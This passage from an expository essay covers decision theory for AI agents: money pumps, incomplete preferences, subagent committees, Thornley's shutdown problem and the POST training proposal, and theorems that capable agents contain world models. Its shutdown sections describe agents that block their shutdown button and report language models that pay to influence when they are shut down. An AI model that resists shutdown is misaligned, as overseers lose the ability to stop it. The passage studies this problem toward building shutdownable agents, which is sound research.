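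Recording only the parcel is a much smaller change. The theorem still applies to a robot that delivers north parcels to A if it came by the stairs and to B if it came by the lift.

According to the post, the theorem allows some rewards before the end but has content only where there are long stretches without any. It also holds approximately for policies that make small mistakes. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, an inconsistent choice implies that the two values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. But the post says that the proof fails completely under uncertainty about the current state. One complication is that the agent may then use the world to store information for itself.

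### Money pumps and the rest of the tree

Another argument for coherent preferences is that agents without them can fall victim to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something it considers worse than what it could have had. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

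Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If the traveller were indifferent, a $10 discount on either holiday would make them prefer that one. But the discount might not create a preference, because the two holidays are too unlike each other. The traveller then has a *preferential gap* between the holidays, and their preferences are incomplete.

Let $A$ be the week in the mountains, $A^-$ the same week with a $10 fee, and $B$ the week by the sea. The traveller prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. The *single-souring money pump* takes two steps:

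1. The traveller holds $A$ and may swap it for $B$.
2. If the traveller now holds $B$, they may swap it for $A^-$.

Neither swap goes against the traveller's preferences. A traveller who tosses a fair coin whenever they have no preference ends up with $A^-$ a quarter of the time, although they could have kept $A$.

A traveller with a memory can easily avoid this. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. At step 2, the traveller remembers turning down $A$, so they reject $A^-$ and keep $B$. Sami Petersen gives a formal rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Among the plans acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not previously worse than any other plan.

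The rule needs internal state, because a traveller who started with $B$ may accept $A^-$, while one who gave up $A$ for $B$ must refuse it. But it doesn't need a complete record. If the only options are mountain and sea holidays with various fees, the traveller need only remember the lowest fee turned down for each.

The rule won't force the traveller to choose something they like less if their preferences are transitive and they know which swaps are coming and how they will respond. Suppose they turned down $A$ and now face $B$ and $C$. The rule would force them to choose against their preferences only if it excluded $B$ as worse than $A$, and $C$ was worse than $B$. But then both options would be worse than $A$, and the traveller would have foreseen this and kept $A$. A traveller who can't foresee the swaps may do badly, but because they lack foresight, not because of the gap in their preferences.

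Gustafsson rules out this defence with *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether an option is rational may depend only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. In both versions of step 2 the traveller can still reach $B$ and $A^-$, so the same options must be permissible in both. If we take the remaining tree as the current state, this principle is slightly weaker than the assumption that actions depend only on the state, since an agent may still choose at random, or by habit, among permissible options.

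*Resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, rejects separability. A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it, even at points where it would choose differently if starting afresh. Machina's mother is resolute when she refuses to toss the coin again.

Gustafsson's principle has some appeal as a claim about rationality, because the traveller can't recover today what they gave up yesterday. But people who cite money pumps in discussions of AI usually want to predict how advanced systems will behave. Thornley replies that this prediction depends on whether an agent can choose resolutely, not on whether doing so is irrational, and an agent clearly can. A money pump is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent with a memory will have complete preferences. This also affects the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

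### Committees inside an agent

An agent can also avoid being used as a money pump by keeping what it has unless it is offered something better. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a swap only if no subagent loses utility and at least one gains.

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
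| $A$, mountains | 4 | 1 |
| $A^-$, mountains with a fee | 3 | 0 |
| $B$, sea | 1 | 4 |

A committee refuses to trade $A$ for $B$ because its first member would lose, and refuses to trade $B$ for $A$ because its second member would, so what it ends up with depends on what it started with. If the modeller leaves the current holding out of the world state, the holding is internal state and the committee seems to have path-dependent preferences.

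The committee never ends up with something worse than an offer it refused. Each swap it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before. If a refused offer were better than the final holding, it would also have been better than what the committee held when the offer came, so the committee would have accepted it. With finitely many options, a large enough committee of this kind can represent any transitive ranking with gaps.

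Wentworth's main example is a market. Traders exchange goods only when both sides agree, and it can be very hard to extract money from them, but a single utility function may not describe the market as a whole. The market's behaviour also depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades.

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such committees have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose the committee expects one more offer. With probability 0.8, the offer will give the first member 3 and take 1 from the second. With probability 0.2, it will take 1 from the first and give the second 3. Under the veto rule, the committee refuses either offer. Before the offer arrives, the members could sign a contract instead.

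| Contract | First member expects | Second member expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both kinds of offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Toss a coin on the likelier kind, accept the other | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The second member won't agree to accept everything, but both members gain from the contract with the coin. A committee that keeps this contract has effectively agreed on a complete ranking, because it acts like a single agent that maximises the first member's utility plus three times the second's. For that agent, the more likely offer is worth $3 - 3 = 0$, so it is indifferent and can toss a coin. The rarer offer is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, so it accepts.

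Once an offer arrives, one member of the committee would want back the veto it gave up in the contract. To keep the contract, the committee must either remember what it signed and stick to it, which is resolute choice again, or permanently replace its two utility functions with the weighted sum.

Thornley replies to the idea that agents will complete their preferences by arguing that they don't need to, because resolute choice already protects them from money pumps. This doesn't fully answer the contract argument, in which a contract brings a gain as well as protection from a loss. But the gain depends on the agent's members having utilities that they can average over different offers. An agent whose preference gaps don't come from competing members of this kind may gain nothing from a contract.

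Petersen considers a different worry, which he calls *trammelling*. As an agent turns down more options, his rule excludes more of its later choices, until the agent might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this effect is limited when the agent can't foresee all the situations it may face. In the holiday example, a traveller who has given up $A$ for $B$ must refuse $A^-$ but can still take or refuse a discounted week in the mountains, so some of the gap remains.

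### A shutdown button and a request

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing an AI agent that people can switch off. In a 2024 theorem, he considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, then under Thornley's conditions it reliably acts to prevent a press, because doing so makes that outcome more likely. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably presses the button itself.

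One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't care what it did to the button, only what happens afterwards. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this leaves out an important part of the history. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep running, but want even more to comply if a person has asked it to stop. The agent might also conclude from the request that continuing to run would be dangerous.

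As in the courier example, the same act at the button can have a different value depending on what came before it, and an agent with a memory can take this into account. Thorstad is right that the theorem needs an assumption about what the agent values. But it doesn't follow that the agents people train will value compliance, and Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering with the button.

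### Agents that toss a coin between short and long runs

The theorem also assumes that the agent has complete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in a particular way. They may prefer one run to another if both last equally long before shutdown, but they have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. He calls this *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

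"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ when it has the choice, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. To satisfy POST, an agent must therefore pick the length of its run at random, and then choose the best run of that length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that teaches agents to do this. The agent goes through the same small environment many times. On its $i$th attempt, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

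$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible run lengths, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The more often the agent repeats a length, the less it earns.

Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda = 0.9$, and the agent always collects as much as it can. Over two attempts it earns the following.

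| Choice of length | First attempt | Second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length twice | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| A fresh fair coin each time | 1 | 1.001 on average | 2.001 |
| A different length each time | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

An agent that could remember its first choice would alternate. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making the attempts indistinguishable to the agent, so it does best by tossing a coin. The absent-minded driver and the two-button agent of Singh and colleagues also do best by randomising because they lack memory, but here the designers remove the agent's memory on purpose. The researchers prove that, with more than one attempt, any policy that maximises expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible given each length.

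They measure these two properties separately. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's distribution over run lengths, which is 1 bit when it chooses between two lengths equally often. *Usefulness* is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

$$\text{usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l P_\pi(L = l)\, \frac{E_\pi(C \mid L = l)}{\max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}(C \mid L = l)}.$$

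In the main experiment, a run lasted four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, and averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Ten agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness.

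The formula divides by $m$, which a designer may not know for a complicated task. In another test, the researchers left out this division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value they tried from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough.

### Larger models and unfamiliar tests

These agents learned a table of actions for one small grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They expected that the lack of memory might cause trouble, because their training algorithms, PPO and A2C, rely on estimates of how good each action is. These estimates may keep oscillating when an agent's reward depends on past choices it can't see.

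Training still worked, though less well than in the single grid. Agents trained with PPO scored 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, and those trained with A2C scored 0.77 and 0.75. They were 11% and 18% more useful, respectively, than agents trained on the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random made the agents less likely to overfit to the training grids.

They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the grids. Each prompt described two coins and a button that gives more time, and offered five courses of action. The model should take the better coin available without the button as often as it takes the better coin available with it. On new prompts, it scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

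In most real decisions about shutdown, an agent can't choose between two certain run lengths and can only change the odds of each. If a POST agent tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, the proposal would fail. Thornley argues that the agent won't do this, because an agent that doesn't mind how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to change the odds. Someone who is content to let a coin toss decide likewise has no reason to pay to bias the coin.

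Under some further conditions, he proves that such an agent compares two uncertain options with the same possible run lengths by adding up their utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is:

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) \quad \text{against} \quad \sum_l u(Y \mid l).$$

For example, an agent may run for one day or for ten. If it does nothing about its shutdown button, each length has probability 1/2, and the agent achieves 5 in a short run and 50 in a long one. If it puts some effort into blocking the button, the probability of a short run falls to 0.1, but the agent achieves 1 less in either case. An ordinary maximiser expects 27.5 from doing nothing and 44.5 from blocking, so it blocks the button. The POST agent compares the unweighted sums, 55 for doing nothing and 53 for blocking, so it leaves the button alone.

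Later experiments tested this prediction on language models, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a post about the same research, identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In an unfamiliar setting, the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on 59% of the prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. The post reports that these shares fell to 1% and 0% after training.

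The training carried over to a new kind of decision, but a model that pays about a quarter of the time is still far from the agent in the theory, which never pays. The experiments used coins and short prompts, so they don't show how a capable agent would behave on long tasks.

Another objection, from Thorstad, is that neutral agents give up too much. If a short run is worth 1 coin and a long one $x$ coins, an agent that always takes the long run gets $x$, while a neutral one averages $(1+x)/2$. The loss grows without limit as $x$ grows, yet both agents have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who decides not to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. The person ignores that not paying affects whether they go to jail, just as the agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

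Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs, which they want to avoid. The disagreement is therefore about whether the protection justifies the loss in performance. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown are still incomplete, and that researchers should settle whether to expect it before accepting a large loss.

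### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about agents that can use memory but not randomness to choose actions. The agent receives a goal and chooses each action by a deterministic rule that may depend on the goal and the whole history. It sees the complete state of a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other.

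A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its *depth* $n$ is the length of its longest list. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to this depth, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough different goals can work out the world's transition probabilities. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

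$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method makes the agent bet on how the world will behave. In the example of the robot with the sticky doors, the right door opens three quarters of the time. An examiner asks the robot to push that door from the hall 100 times and lets it choose between two goals with its first command. If the command is "wait", the robot succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it is "left", the robot succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times.

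An ideal agent goes left when $k$ is 74 or lower and waits when $k$ is 75 or higher. By trying different values of $k$, the examiner can find where the agent switches and estimate that the door opens about 75% of the time, without pushing the door or looking inside the robot. A less capable agent may switch at a slightly different point, so the error in the estimate depends on $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 201, the error bound for this door is about 0.046.

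Even this simple task needs some memory or a clock. In the hall, the robot has to give one command to place its bet and then a different one to push the door. No policy that depends only on the room and the goal could do both.

An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an examiner may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. For agents with longer goals, the theorem establishes only that their policy contains this information, not that they use it to plan.

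The experiments used agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The transition probabilities could still be recovered with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

People often cite the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970) as proof that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with this theorem, which they say shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment acts deterministically. A controller that always does the same thing is deterministic, but we can learn nothing about the world from its behaviour.

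### Betting with a coin

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent can succeed without knowing much by betting at random only if its failure rate is high. The theorem that an agent's bets reveal what it knows extends to randomised policies if the failure rate $\delta$ is below 1/2.

The reason for this limit is easy to see in the door example. Let $F$ be the probability that the door opens at most $k$ times. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its bet succeeds with probability

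$$\tfrac{1}{2}F + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The best possible agent succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never more than 1/2. Yet it bets the same way for every $k$, so its bets give no information about the door.

An agent with a lower failure rate must favour the better bet when the difference is large enough. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must choose the better bet more than half the time whenever that bet succeeds with probability above about 0.56. An examiner can therefore look for the value of $k$ at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. This takes many fresh runs for each $k$, unless the examiner can read the agent's probabilities directly.

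The estimate is also less precise. For the sticky door, with the same failure rate and goals of depth 201, the bound rises from about 0.046 to about 0.071. It still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so a randomising agent that handles long tasks well must also have learned how its world works.

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't see the whole state. Cifuentes extends the theorem to this case too, so a sufficiently capable general agent needs a world model even if it has a source of randomness or sees only part of the world.
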